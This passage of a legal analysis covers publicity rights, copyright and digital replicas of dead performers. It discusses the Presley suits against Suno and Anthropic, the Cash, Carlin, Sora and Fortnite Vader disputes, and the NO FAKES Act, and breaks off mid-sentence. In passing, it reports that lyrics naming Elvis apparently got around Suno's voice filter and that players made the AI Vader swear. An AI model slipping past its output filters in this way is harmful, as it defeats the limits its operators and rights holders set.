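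### *Hart* and *Keller*: realistic game characters

Ryan Hart played quarterback for Rutgers University. The Rutgers quarterback in Electronic Arts' *NCAA Football 2006* wore number 13, stood 6 feet 2 inches tall, weighed 197 pounds and shared Hart's home town and class year (Justia, *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc*, 2013). The trial judge ruled for the company on First Amendment grounds. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc* (2013), the Third Circuit reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Greenaway.

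All three appeal judges in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* chose the transformative use test, but only two thought the company had failed it (*It's in the Game*, 2013). The game's avatar had Hart's hair colour, hairstyle and skin tone, and wore accessories like his (Smolla, 2013). It also played college football in a crowded stadium, as Hart had. Loeb & Loeb's *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc* (2013) compares this with an earlier California case, *No Doubt v. Activision*, in which a game showed the members of a rock band performing as a rock band.

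The court ruled against the company even though players of the football game could change the avatar's appearance. Tushnet (2013) points out the odd result that the company could use a real photograph of Hart in the game but not a computer-generated figure that resembled him. The court found the use of the photograph transformative because it was part of a montage.

Much depended on whether the judges examined the player's likeness or the whole game. Jackson Walker's *Third Circuit Reverses Summary Judgment in Favor of Video Game Maker* notes that the majority focused on the likeness and not on the game's other creative features. Judge Ambro, who had ruled for the narrator's estate in *Facenda*, dissented because he would have considered the game as a whole. The Ninth Circuit split two to one in the same way later that year, when Sam Keller, another former college quarterback, sued the company.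 Both courts refused to apply the more lenient *Rogers* test, which comes from trademark law.

### *De Havilland*: an actress playing a living star

*Feud: Bette and Joan* (2017) was an eight-part television drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played Davis's friend Olivia de Havilland for less than 17 of its 392 minutes, partly in an interview the writers invented. De Havilland had not agreed to the portrayal, and she sued the network, FX. Her valuation expert estimated a fair price for the rights at between $1.38 million and $2.1 million.

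The trial judge let Olivia de Havilland's claims proceed, finding nothing transformative in the portrayal because FX had admitted that it wanted to portray her as realistically as possible. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), pointing out that, on this reasoning, the most accurate portrayals would carry the greatest risk of liability. The court also doubted that a television drama was a "product" under section 3344, but did not decide the point.

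De Havilland's witnesses said that producers normally obtain consent before portraying a well-known living person. The judges replied that producers may pay for someone's memories, or to avoid a lawsuit, but the First Amendment does not require them to. They thought the transformative use test suited merchandise better than films. The FX series met the test anyway, because de Havilland's character took up only 4.2 per cent of it and its value came mainly from its creators and cast.

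The courts in *Hart* and *De Havilland* used the same test, but the Third Circuit applied it to Hart's likeness and the California court applied it to the whole series. If the California court had looked only at Zeta-Jones's scenes, it would have found a close imitation of de Havilland giving an interview, as she often had. Hart would have been one of a great many players if the Third Circuit had considered the whole football game.

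### The test applied to three synthetic works

A producer might license a dead singer's best-known songs and tour a realistic replica that performs them much as the singer did, without an agreement with the singer's estate. This show would probably fail the test. People would buy tickets because of the singer's fame, and the replica would do exactly what he did for a living. Mosk cited with approval *Estate of Presley v. Russen*, a New Jersey case about an Elvis tribute show, in which the judge thought that a mere imitation, however skilful, had no real creative component of its own. A state can still allow such shows. Nevada's statute permits celebrity impersonators, as Lee notes, but a law written for humans might not cover software.

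A biographical film that uses a replica instead of an actor to play the singer is much harder to assess. The producer would cite *Guglielmi* and *De Havilland* to argue that the script, the direction and the other performances make the singer's likeness one ingredient of a larger work. The estate would cite *Hart* to argue that the replica looks like the singer and does what he did.

*De Havilland* is of limited help to this producer, because the singer would be on screen for most of the film, compared with 4 per cent for the portrayal in that case. The judges also gave weight to the skill and reputation of the cast, and using a replica would remove the leading actor's contribution. The producer still has the better argument for scenes about the singer's marriage or debts, because they are commentary on his life. The estate has a stronger case if the film contains long, faithful concert scenes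 that people could watch instead of an authorised show.

In California and New York, statutory exemptions for biographical works will often settle a likeness claim without a constitutional argument. Tennessee's exemptions depend on the First Amendment, so a producer there would have to rely on court decisions applying it.

An obvious parody is the easiest of the three. In a comedy sketch, the singer's replica might enter a contest for singers who imitate him and come last. The joke expresses something beyond the likeness, and the sketch would not substitute for a concert. Mosk approved of *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players* (1996), in which a federal appeals court protected trading cards that mocked baseball players. A realistic face should not change the result if the situation is plainly absurd. But a producer could not protect a two-hour concert by opening it with one joke, because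 judges ask whether the creative or the imitative elements predominate.

The test gives no clear answer for ordinary fiction. If a dead film star's replica plays a detective in a new story, the plot and character may be original, but the replica is doing what the star did for a living. A new song in a cloned voice raises the same problem, because the melody and lyrics are new but the voice is a literal imitation and may be the main reason anyone listens. In both cases, the result probably depends on whether the judge examines the likeness alone or the whole work.

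Many courts do not use this test. Missouri courts, for example, ask whether a use is predominantly exploitative or predominantly expressive. The U.S. Copyright Office cites scholars who have counted at least five balancing tests and quotes one who calls this area of law a "dumpster fire". A film released nationally may have to satisfy several of these tests.

### Two views of replica laws

These cases have divided the entertainment industry for decades. In *Comedy III*, the Screen Actors Guild and Elvis Presley Enterprises supported the owners of the Three Stooges' rights. In de Havilland's case against FX, the guild's successor, SAG-AFTRA, supported de Havilland, while the Motion Picture Association, Netflix and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported FX. The table lists the main arguments on each side.

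| | For performers and estates | For studios and civil liberties groups |
|---|---|---|
| What a replica takes | The performance itself, which is how a performer earns a living | Nothing more than an actor takes by playing a real person |
| Closest precedents | *Zacchini* and *Hart* | *Guglielmi* and *De Havilland* |
| The main danger | Producers use replicas to avoid hiring and paying performers | Heirs use a broad right to control how others tell history |

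In *Digital Replicas* (2023), a law student's article, Curren bases the case for performers on *Zacchini*, where she says the Supreme Court recognised a need to protect the economic value of a performance. She argues that a replica threatens that value because a studio that has one no longer needs to hire the actor. This argument is persuasive for living actors but weaker for dead ones, who cannot lose work, although their estates can lose licence fees and living actors can lose parts to their replicas.

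Studios can quote the California Court of Appeal, which wrote that a person portrayed in a film "does not own history". This argument is strongest for documentaries and biographies. The Motion Picture Association gave the example of a documentary that uses replicas to re-create events nobody filmed. The argument does not justify letting a studio cast a dead star as a fictional detective, because that film would have nothing to do with the star's life.

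SAG-AFTRA and the studios are closer on biography than their court filings suggest. Their 2023 contract lets the studios make some replicas without consent if the First Amendment protects the use, and it lists satire, parody, docudrama and historical or biographical works as examples. The harder dispute is over other fiction and music, and over who should bear the legal uncertainty. The Motion Picture Association wants fixed exemptions so that filmmakers know what is lawful before they spend money, while the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, wants judges to weigh each case.

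The U.S. Copyright Office sided with the record labels on this point. It warned that an exemption for all expressive works could make a replica law "toothless" against voice clones in music. It would have judges consider the purpose of the use, whether the replica was relevant to that purpose, whether anyone meant to deceive, whether the replica was labelled, and how much harm resulted. The Office thought this would leave room for a remake of *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*, a comedy about time travel, that used unauthorised replicas of historical figures. A cautious studio might still avoid such a film because it could not be sure the film was lawful until a judge had weighed the factors. In *Zacchini*, Powell had a similar worry about news editors.

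### A ruling on election deepfakes

California has already lost a First Amendment case over a deepfake law, though not over AB 1836. Christopher Kohls had posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and he challenged AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. That 2024 state law targeted materially deceptive media about candidates and elections and required a prominent label on satire. In August 2025 a federal trial judge held that the law violated the First Amendment because it discriminated against speech based on its content and restricted more speech than necessary.

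Only part of this reasoning applies to performers. Kohls's video was political satire, which receives the strongest protection, while AB 1836 exempts satire and parody without requiring a label. AB 1836 also protects an interest that heirs can license, and under *Zacchini*, states may protect the economic value of a performance.

A studio could still argue that AB 1836 regulates speech by its content, because liability depends on whom a film depicts and how. The Ninth Circuit took that view of California's older publicity law in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), in which a soldier claimed that the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on his life. The court held that the state needed a compelling reason to restrict such a film and did not have one. It distinguished *Zacchini* partly because the soldier had not built a performance or a marketable identity that the film-makers took. A dead singer's estate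 could answer that the singer had built such a performance or identity and that the studio took it.

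## Deceased performers: the three laws applied to actual cases

### Presley v. Suno: the songs

Elvis Presley died in Memphis in August 1977. On 6 November 2026, the companies that control his identity and the rights to hundreds of songs sued Suno in a federal court in northern California. Elvis Presley Enterprises, which belongs to the licensing company Authentic Brands Group, is the lead plaintiff. The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) names Raleigh Music Publishing as another plaintiff.

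According to *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Suno infringed the copyright in 859 works, bypassed technical protections, and removed or altered copyright management information, such as a work's title and owner. They also bring two claims under Tennessee law, one under the ELVIS Act and one under the state's common-law right of publicity. So (2026) lists no claim under the Lanham Act.

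Elvis Presley Enterprises submitted almost 50 recordings as examples, and the Raleigh group added three that allegedly copy its own songs. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026) describes video exhibits of Suno's platform producing songs in a voice like Presley's. The plaintiffs' lawyers stress that Presley is not singing in any of them, call the exhibits "synthetic and unlicensed uses of Elvis' voice and likeness", and say that hundreds or thousands more exist.

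A single AI-generated song can support a copyright claim, a publicity claim or both. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026) lists "Don't Be Cruel", "All Shook Up" and "Can't Help Falling in Love" among the songs in the suit. If Suno produced the melody and words of "Don't Be Cruel" in a Presley-like voice, the publisher could sue over the song and the estate over the voice. Only the estate would have a claim if the same voice sang new words to a new tune, and only the publisher would if an unfamiliar voice sang "Don't Be Cruel".

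The lawyers insist that the exhibits are synthetic, which helps the estate but would hurt anyone who claimed that the exhibits infringe Presley's records, because section 114(b) permits imitating the sound of a recording. That rule does not apply to songs, so it matters less to these plaintiffs. Sony's RCA label controls Presley's master recordings, and Sony is suing Suno separately.

Suno has argued in earlier cases that fair use protects its copying for training. It had also recently said that its software does not repeat melodies from other people's songs, but the plaintiffs offer their recordings as proof that it does. They are in a stronger position than the country singer Tony Justice, who had not identified any output that resembled his own songs.

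Copyright also accounts for much of the money at stake. A copyright owner who registered in time may choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The court sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If all 859 works qualified for the maximum, the total would be about $129 million. The award depends on the number of works infringed, so a thousand generated versions of "All Shook Up" would count once. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that this suit and a parallel one by Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style, demand hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages.

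The Tennessee statute sets no comparable minimum. An estate can recover its actual damages and the profits attributable to the infringement, but it would be hard to work out how much of Suno's subscription income came from people who wanted to hear Presley.

### Presley v. Suno: the voice

The estate must own a right that survived Presley's death, and courts once disagreed about whether his did. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit held in *Memphis Development v. Factors* that his right of publicity had ended when he died, so a foundation could give pewter statuettes of him to its donors. Tennessee passed its statute in 1984, and in 1987 a state appeals court held in *Elvis Presley International Memorial Foundation v. Crowell* that the right had also survived under common law. The statute's ten-year term ended that August, and the right has since depended on continued commercial use. Suno could hardly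 argue that the right has lapsed, because the estate still uses Presley's identity commercially.

Suno's use of Presley's voice is more open to dispute. The ELVIS Act's rule on tools is a poor fit for a general music generator. The estate has a better argument under the rule against making a person's voice available without authorisation, because the recordings are direct evidence of what Suno's software delivers. But that rule requires Suno to have known that the use was unauthorised. Suno certainly knew that it had no licence from the estate, but it may reply that it did not know its software was still producing Presley's voice, since it had installed filters to prevent this.

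The complaint describes several features of the voice, including its "warm velvety resonance" and the way Presley changed his technique within a single song. The changes in technique are closer to style, which other singers may adopt. Even so, the estate has an easier task than Tom Waits had, because the Tennessee statute does not require listeners to believe that the real singer is performing, and they can identify Presley even if they think they are hearing an impersonator.

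Suno has argued in Jason Isbell's suit that artists' names in prompts work as shorthand for genres, according to Costa. The Presley plaintiffs call this "unequivocally false". They say that as recently as October 2026 the platform produced a Presley-like vocal from lyrics containing his name. That example is awkward for Suno because a name in the lyrics is not an instruction about style. It also suggests a way around the filter on prompts. There is an innocent explanation, though, since a human singer given lyrics about Elvis might well slip into an impression too. The estate's case would be stronger if the same voice appeared when the lyrics mentioned Elvis only in passing.

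Vermeer thinks these recordings will be harder to rebut than a theory about training data. This seems right, but Suno will want to know who typed the prompts. If the plaintiffs' lawyers did, the songs would prove what the software can do, but not that customers use it that way. The complaint also makes a version of the training argument when it asserts that Presley's identity is "stored on servers and harnessed by Suno". That argument is more vulnerable to preemption than the one based on the recordings, as is Isbell's.

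Suno may also dispute whether Tennessee law applies, since it is a Massachusetts company facing a Tennessee claim in a California court. Presley's heirs have a right because of where he was domiciled, but that does not show that anyone violated the right in Tennessee. The plaintiffs could respond with evidence about subscribers in Tennessee. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind this court, accepted a similar connection when it let Washington apply its own law to Hendrix merchandise sold in the state.

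In public, Suno repeated its reply to Isbell almost word for word, pointed to its filters, and told Henderson it would keep adding safeguards. The court has not decided whether Suno infringed anything.

The plaintiffs want an injunction, the destruction of unauthorised copies, and a full record of the training data. Deleting a dataset would not by itself stop a model already trained on it from imitating Presley's voice. For that, the estate would need an order that covers the model's output, and its Tennessee claims support such an order better than its copyright claims do.

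### The Presley suit against Anthropic

Two weeks earlier, on 23 October 2026, owners of Presley's music had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They allege that it trained Claude on 274 songs without permission and are seeking more than $41 million, according to Direct Input Music Magazine's *Elvis Presley’s Music Owners Sue Anthropic in $41 Million AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). That matches the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, which comes to $41.1 million for 274 works.

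This is a copyright dispute, and the reported allegations would be the same if Presley had never sung the songs. Lyrics are a fixed work, and a company may need permission to copy them no matter who made them famous. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that Claude imitates a voice or that anyone associates its answers with Presley, and winning would not give them any control over his voice.

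Fair use will probably be the main issue, as it was in authors' suits over language models. Evidence of market harm, which was missing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, may be easier to find for lyrics because websites already pay to display them.

Eight Mile Style's suit against Suno shows the same division of rights for a living performer, Eminem. The company controls the publishing rights to hundreds of his compositions, and its complaint includes examples that allegedly reproduce his lyrics and vocal style. But Eminem is not a plaintiff, as The Express Tribune points out. Owning the lyrics to "Lose Yourself" does not in itself allow a publisher to sue over Eminem's voice.

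### Cash v. Coca-Cola: a human sound-alike

In August 2025 Coca-Cola launched a national advertising campaign for the start of the college football season. The singer sounded like Johnny Cash, who died in Tennessee in 2003. Cash's estate alleges that an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to sound "as close as possible" to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). The John R. Cash Revocable Trust sued in federal court in Nashville on 25 November 2025. Curcio's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Alleged Unauthorized Vocal Imitation* (2025) calls the suit one of the first major cases under the ELVIS Act.

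The trust makes claims under the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's consumer protection law and the Lanham Act. It makes no copyright claim because the dispute is over Cash's voice rather than a song. GW Law's online database of music disputes normally compares two works, but its entry for this case lists Cash's voice in place of one of them. The entry identifies the advertisement's song as "Go the Distance" and the singer as Shawn Barker. It includes "Folsom Prison Blues" only as a well-known example of how Cash sounded, since the suit does not concern that recording.

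Cash's ELVIS Act claim is simpler than Presley's. Coca-Cola used the voice to sell a drink, so the claim doesn't depend on whether a general-purpose tool falls within the Act. The Act also appears to cover human sound-alikes such as Barker. The first ten years after Cash's death ended in 2013, but his records have remained on sale, which should keep the right in force.

Barker is a tribute singer, but his low voice and years of practice may also suit him to work that has nothing to do with Cash. Coca-Cola could say that it wanted a deep country baritone. The complaint's most important allegation is therefore the one about the agency's purpose. If emails or creative briefs show that the agency asked for someone who sounded like Cash, the case will closely resemble *Midler* and *Waits*. If they show only that it asked for a country singer, the trust will have to rely much more on what listeners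 heard.

Coca-Cola might also try the preemption defence that failed in *Midler* and *Waits*, since a federal court in Tennessee need not follow those decisions. The argument is weaker here than it was for Ford, whose agency had re-created one of Midler's records. The trust objects to the use of Cash's voice on a different song, so its claim does not prevent anyone from making and selling a sound-alike record of "Folsom Prison Blues".

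For the Lanham Act claim, the trust must show that viewers were likely to think it had approved the advertisement. A survey could test this, but it would have to separate viewers who thought they were hearing Cash from those who were only reminded of him, because only the first group would have much reason to infer that his estate was involved.

The consumer protection claim may add little. Tennessee's consumer protection statute lets a private plaintiff recover for a loss of money or property caused by an unfair or deceptive act, but the trust's loss is essentially the licence fee it would seek under the ELVIS Act. Such a claim can also fail, as it did in the Justice suit against Suno. The judge dismissed the musicians' claim under that statute because they had not addressed the claim's deficiencies, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026).

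Coca-Cola filed its answer in May 2026. An answer admits or denies each allegation and sets out the defendant's defences, so it does not settle whether the advertisement broke the law.

The trust might have had a weaker case if Cash had died a Californian. The common-law right that protected Midler from a sound-alike ends at death. California's postmortem statute covers a dead person's "voice", but a judge might read that word as narrowly as the court in *Midler* read it in the statute for living people. The newer California rule covers only computer-generated replicas. On that narrow reading, an advertiser could owe a dead Californian's estate damages for using a voice clone but not for hiring an impersonator, unless the advertisement also misled people about endorsement.

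### An imitation that an estate released

An estate may also have to defend against a claim about an imitation. Sony released the album *Michael* in 2010, the year after Michael Jackson died, with his estate's involvement. In *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a fan sued under California's consumer protection laws, alleging that an impersonator had sung several of the tracks, according to the D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI*.

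None of the three laws would have helped the buyer. She owned no copyright or trademark, and Jackson's estate held his right of publicity. She complained that she had paid for recordings of Jackson and received recordings of another singer. Sony argued that its statements about who was singing were part of an artistic work and had full First Amendment protection. In 2022, the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, to which consumer law could apply. It did not decide who had sung the tracks. Sony and the estate removed the songs from streaming services and settled.

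The ruling matters for licensed replicas because a label can be false even when an heir has consented to the replica. A record company with every necessary licence could still face a consumer claim if it sold a cloned vocal as a lost recording. It could avoid most of the risk by saying on the cover that software generated the voice.

### The George Carlin special

In January 2024 the comedy podcast *Dudesy* released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of new stand-up in an imitation of Carlin's voice, with AI-generated pictures. Carlin died in California in 2008. The special opened with a statement that the voice was not his and that an AI had studied his work to impersonate him. Later that month Carlin's estate sued the podcast's company and its hosts, Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, in federal court in Los Angeles for infringing copyright and violating his right of publicity.

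The copyright claim depended on how the hosts had made the special. The estate alleged they had copied decades of Carlin's routines to train an AI. After it sued, a spokeswoman for Sasso said Kultgen had written the whole script. If that was true, writing the jokes required no training data, and copyright does not stop a writer from imitating a comedian's rhythm and opinions. Whoever cloned the voice presumably copied some recordings, but the finished speech would have contained none of Carlin's recorded sounds.

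The publicity claim was weak for a different reason, because California's postmortem statute at the time generally did not cover entertainment programmes. The hosts could have compared their special to the film about Valentino. The estate could have replied that the special was closer to *Zacchini* because it was a substitute for Carlin's act rather than a story about him.

The parties settled in April 2024, so no judge ruled on these arguments. The defendants agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. The estate got roughly what it could have hoped to win at trial, in under three months and despite the gaps in the law. Two podcasters facing a large legal bill had good reasons to settle, so the outcome is poor evidence of who would have won.

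The same special would be riskier today, because AB 1836 would apply and the disclaimer at the start would not be a defence. The hosts would probably rely on the exemption for satire and parody. Much of the special satirised current events rather than Carlin, and the statute does not say whether satire must be aimed at the person whose replica delivers it. Under the transformative use test, the new jokes would help the hosts, but their replica did exactly what Carlin had done for a living, and his name was the main reason to listen.

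### Sora and the historical figures

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social media app, on 30 September 2025. The app required consent before users could put a living person's likeness in a video, but it let them depict historical figures. Users soon made videos, some of them crude or racist, of dead entertainers and of Martin Luther King Jr. Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

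On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him because some users had made disrespectful ones. OpenAI said that depicting historical figures involved strong free speech interests, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses were used. It said it would let authorised representatives of dead figures ask it to block the figures' likenesses.

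King's estate had unusually strong rights. In 1982 the Georgia Supreme Court ruled against a company selling plastic busts of King. It held that his right of publicity had passed to his heirs, even though he had never exploited it commercially. The estate also controls the copyright in the "I Have a Dream" speech, which it enforced against the broadcaster CBS in the 1990s. A clip in which a synthetic King recites the speech may therefore infringe that copyright. If the synthetic King shouts about a video game instead, the copyright is irrelevant and the estate needs its right of publicity.

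A trademark claim would be harder, because few viewers could believe that King's estate had approved the cruder videos. False endorsement law is therefore least useful to families against the videos that upset them most, since an insulting clip is less likely to look like an endorsement.

The First Amendment would also have made a lawsuit difficult. King was a political leader, and a video that uses him to criticise present-day politics resembles the satire that a federal judge protected in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A video of him stealing from a shop is harder to defend as commentary, but judges do not usually consider whether a joke is in good taste. OpenAI did not have to decide which videos the First Amendment protects, since a private company can refuse to generate lawful speech.

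OpenAI's policy left it to the family to object, whereas the replica statutes require consent first. Under California's AB 1836, silence from Robin Williams's heirs would not have counted as consent. Williams had planned for this problem through a trust that restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death in 2014.

The policy was also broader than the law because it did not depend on domicile or date of death, so it could help families who had no postmortem right. For example, the heirs of a New York singer who died in 1970 could ask OpenAI to block her likeness. But they would have no legal right to insist, and the request would not affect other companies' software.

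### A licensed performance: Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite*. Players could ask him questions, and AI generated his answers in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died in New York in September 2024. Jones had agreed to let Lucasfilm, which owns *Star Wars*, re-create his voice for the role. His family supported the *Fortnite* version and said he had wanted fans of all ages to keep hearing the character.

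The contracts are not public, but the three laws indicate what they had to cover.

| Law | What needs permission | Who can normally give it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The character of Darth Vader, and any film recordings used to build the voice clone | Lucasfilm |
| Trademark | The character's name and the sound of his breathing, which Lucasfilm has registered as a mark | Lucasfilm |
| Right of publicity | Jones's voice, for the particular use | Jones's heirs, or Lucasfilm if he had transferred the right |

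After *Wendt*, the case about robots in *Cheers* bars, Epic could not safely rely on a licence for the character alone. Jones's agreement may have covered games as well as films, in which case Epic did not legally need his heirs' consent. But he agreed before most people had encountered a character that could hold a conversation, and it is unclear whether a contract that permits new scripted lines also covers lines improvised by AI.

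The difference between scripted and improvised speech may also have mattered in New York, where Jones's heirs hold a right until 2064 if he was domiciled there. In May 2025, the state's replica rule covered fictional characters only in a "scripted" audiovisual work, and Epic could have argued that Vader's answers had no script. The December 2025 amendment removed that restriction, so a studio making a similar character now has a stronger reason to get the heirs' written consent.

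A licence for generated speech also needs terms that an ordinary acting contract does not. Within hours of the launch, players got the Vader character to swear, and Epic had to change the software. The heirs would want the licence to specify which subjects the voice must avoid, who checks the output, and what happens to the voice model when the licence ends. They would also want it to bar the company from using the model for another character. If the licence permits only Darth Vader, using the voice to advertise insurance would breach the contract and probably violate the right of publicity.

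Although the family had consented, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge, arguing that an Epic company had replaced the work of human voice actors without first bargaining with the union. The union objected on behalf of the living actors who might otherwise have voiced Vader, whose interests none of the three laws protects. It did not dispute that performers and their estates may license digital replicas.

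Music companies have begun to separate these permissions in the same way. Warner's agreement with Suno, for example, includes an opt-in for artists' identities (Whitford, 2025, *Warner-Suno licensing deal latest to result from AI music copyright suits*). For a dead artist, the opt-in would presumably have to come from whoever inherited or bought the right of publicity. If the artist's state recognises no postmortem right, the law may not require anyone's consent, although Warner could still ask the family.

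### The disputes compared

The table shows which claims each plaintiff pleaded and what happened to each one. It includes *Facenda*, the suit over the late football narrator's voice, because a court decided part of it.

| Dispute | Copyright | Trademark | Right of publicity | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presley plaintiffs v. Suno | Pleaded, over 859 works | None reported | Pleaded, under the ELVIS Act and Tennessee common law | Undecided |
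| Presley plaintiffs v. Anthropic | Pleaded, over 274 songs | None reported | None reported | Undecided |
| Cash trust v. Coca-Cola | Not pleaded | Pleaded, under the Lanham Act | Pleaded, under the ELVIS Act | Coca-Cola answered in May 2026 |
| Carlin estate v. *Dudesy* | Pleaded | Not pleaded | Pleaded, under California law | Settled in 2024 |
| *Serova v. Sony* | Not pleaded | Not pleaded | Not pleaded | Consumer claim allowed to proceed, then settled |
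| King estate and OpenAI | No suit | No suit | No suit | OpenAI paused videos of King in 2025 |
| *Facenda v. NFL Films* | Not pleaded; the league's preemption defence failed | Sent back for trial in 2008 | Decided for the estate | Publicity ruling still stands as precedent in the Third Circuit |

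## The proposed federal right in digital replicas

State law currently determines whether performers and heirs can stop a digital replica, and it varies widely. A federal right would give everyone in the country the same minimum protection. The main proposal, the NO FAKES Act of 2026, would also clarify when performers and heirs can hold online platforms responsible for replicas that users upload.

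### Platforms and Section 230

Most replicas reach the public through websites that did not make them. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, generally bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a video can therefore sue the person who made it but usually not the site that hosts it. The section does not protect a company from liability for material it creates itself, so Lovo could not have used it to defend its own advertisements.

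Section 230(e)(2) makes an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal copyright and trademark claims fall within it, but appeals courts disagree about whether state-law publicity claims do.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that hosted websites or processed their payments, alleging that the sites used its models' pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property law covers only federal law, so Section 230 barred the state publicity claim. The judges reasoned that state laws differ widely and a website is visible in every state at once, so letting each state define intellectual property for itself would remove the protection from state law that Congress meant to give websites.

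The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, and the picture later appeared on Facebook in an advertisement for a dating app. The court held 2–1 that her claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute was an intellectual property claim, so Section 230 did not protect Facebook. It did not decide whether claims under other states' publicity laws also qualify.

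The Third Circuit's reading fits the statute better. Congress wrote "any law", and in neighbouring provisions it specified "federal" or "state" when it meant only one. But the Ninth Circuit's practical concern is serious, because a site would have to follow the publicity laws of dozens of states. Because the circuits disagree, an heir with a good claim over a cloned voice may be able to sue the host in Pennsylvania but not in California, where many of the largest platforms are based.

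### The Copyright Office's recommendations

In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a new federal right, separate from copyright, that would protect everyone and not just celebrities. It would cover distributing an unauthorised digital replica to the public, even if no one made money from it, but not creating one. The Office declined to recommend extending the right to artistic style.

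The Office thought people should be able to license their replicas but not assign the right, since someone who sells it outright permanently loses control over their own face or voice. It also wanted time limits on licences and extra safeguards for children. It thought the right should last at least for a person's lifetime, but that any protection after death should be limited, perhaps with an extension if the person's identity is still in commercial use.

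The Office recommended excluding the new right from Section 230 and protecting platforms that remove replicas after receiving notice. It wanted federal law to set a minimum level of protection that states could exceed.

Denmark's government instead proposed adding likeness protection to the country's Copyright Act in June 2025. Its draft would give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice, with an exception for satire and parody. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death. A separate rule would protect performers against imitations of their performances. The government planned for the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026.

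A right in digital replicas fits more easily into Danish copyright law than into US copyright law, because Danish law already includes rights for performers and record producers as well as authors. The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to authors for their writings, and a person's face is not a writing. The NO FAKES Act relies instead on Congress's power to regulate commerce between states.

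### Who would hold the right

The bill's full title is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced the current version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts this as the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, starting with a discussion draft in 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill in June, and the amended text appears in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

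The bill's definition of a digital replica closely follows California's. A replica must be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. The definition includes still images but not human sound-alikes, so the bill would not have helped Bette Midler and would not cover the Johnny Cash tribute singer in the Coca-Cola advertisement.

Everyone would have this right, including people whose identities have no commercial value. Nobody could assign it while alive, and the committee added that creditors could not take it through bankruptcy or a court order. A living adult could license it for up to ten years at a time. The person would have to sign a written licence that describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A child's licence would need court approval, last no more than five years and end when the child turns 18. These rules would not apply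 to a licence under a union contract that addresses digital replicas, so SAG-AFTRA and the studios could agree on their own terms.

The ten-year limit gives only partial protection, because a replica made under a licence can stay in use after the licence expires, as long as the use fits the licence's terms. A studio could make a film in the ninth year and keep streaming it for decades. The bill also imposes no liability for conduct covered by a contract signed before it becomes law. An actor who signed a broad, perpetual assignment as a newcomer might therefore gain no protection against the company that holds it.

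### Protection after death

The right would pass to heirs by will or under the ordinary inheritance rules, and the heirs, unlike the performer, could sell it outright. It would last for ten years after the performer's death, whether or not anyone used it. The owner could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death.

To renew, the owner must have made authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the last two years of the current period. The committee made this much easier by adding that a recording or film on sale counts as use if people can readily identify the performer in it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a similar rule. But the federal bill would also require the owner to file a notice with the Copyright Office during those two years, under penalty of perjury. The Office would publish a directory of these registrations, so a producer could check whether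 someone still claimed an older performer's rights.

The bill also covers people who died before it becomes law. If a person died at least ten years before enactment, the owner of the right would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show that the person's identity was in use during the two years before enactment.

The proposed federal right would not depend on domicile. Marilyn Monroe's successors, who lost in the Ninth Circuit because her estate had said she was domiciled in New York, could register a right lasting until August 2032. It would cover only digital replicas, so the photographers' archives could keep selling their pictures of her. James Dean's heirs could not register the right because he died more than 70 years ago.

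For people who are already dead, the bill gives the right to their "executors, heirs, assignees, or devisees" without ranking them. This could lead to a dispute if a singer left her estate to a friend and her children claimed the new right as heirs. Courts would probably look to the will, but the sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

### Liability for replicas and for tools

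A person or company would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, even if the use was not commercial. Someone who does not run an online service would be liable only if they actually knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. They would still avoid liability if they removed the replica as soon as feasible after learning that it was unauthorised.

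A separate rule covers tools. It applies to a product or service that meets any of three conditions:

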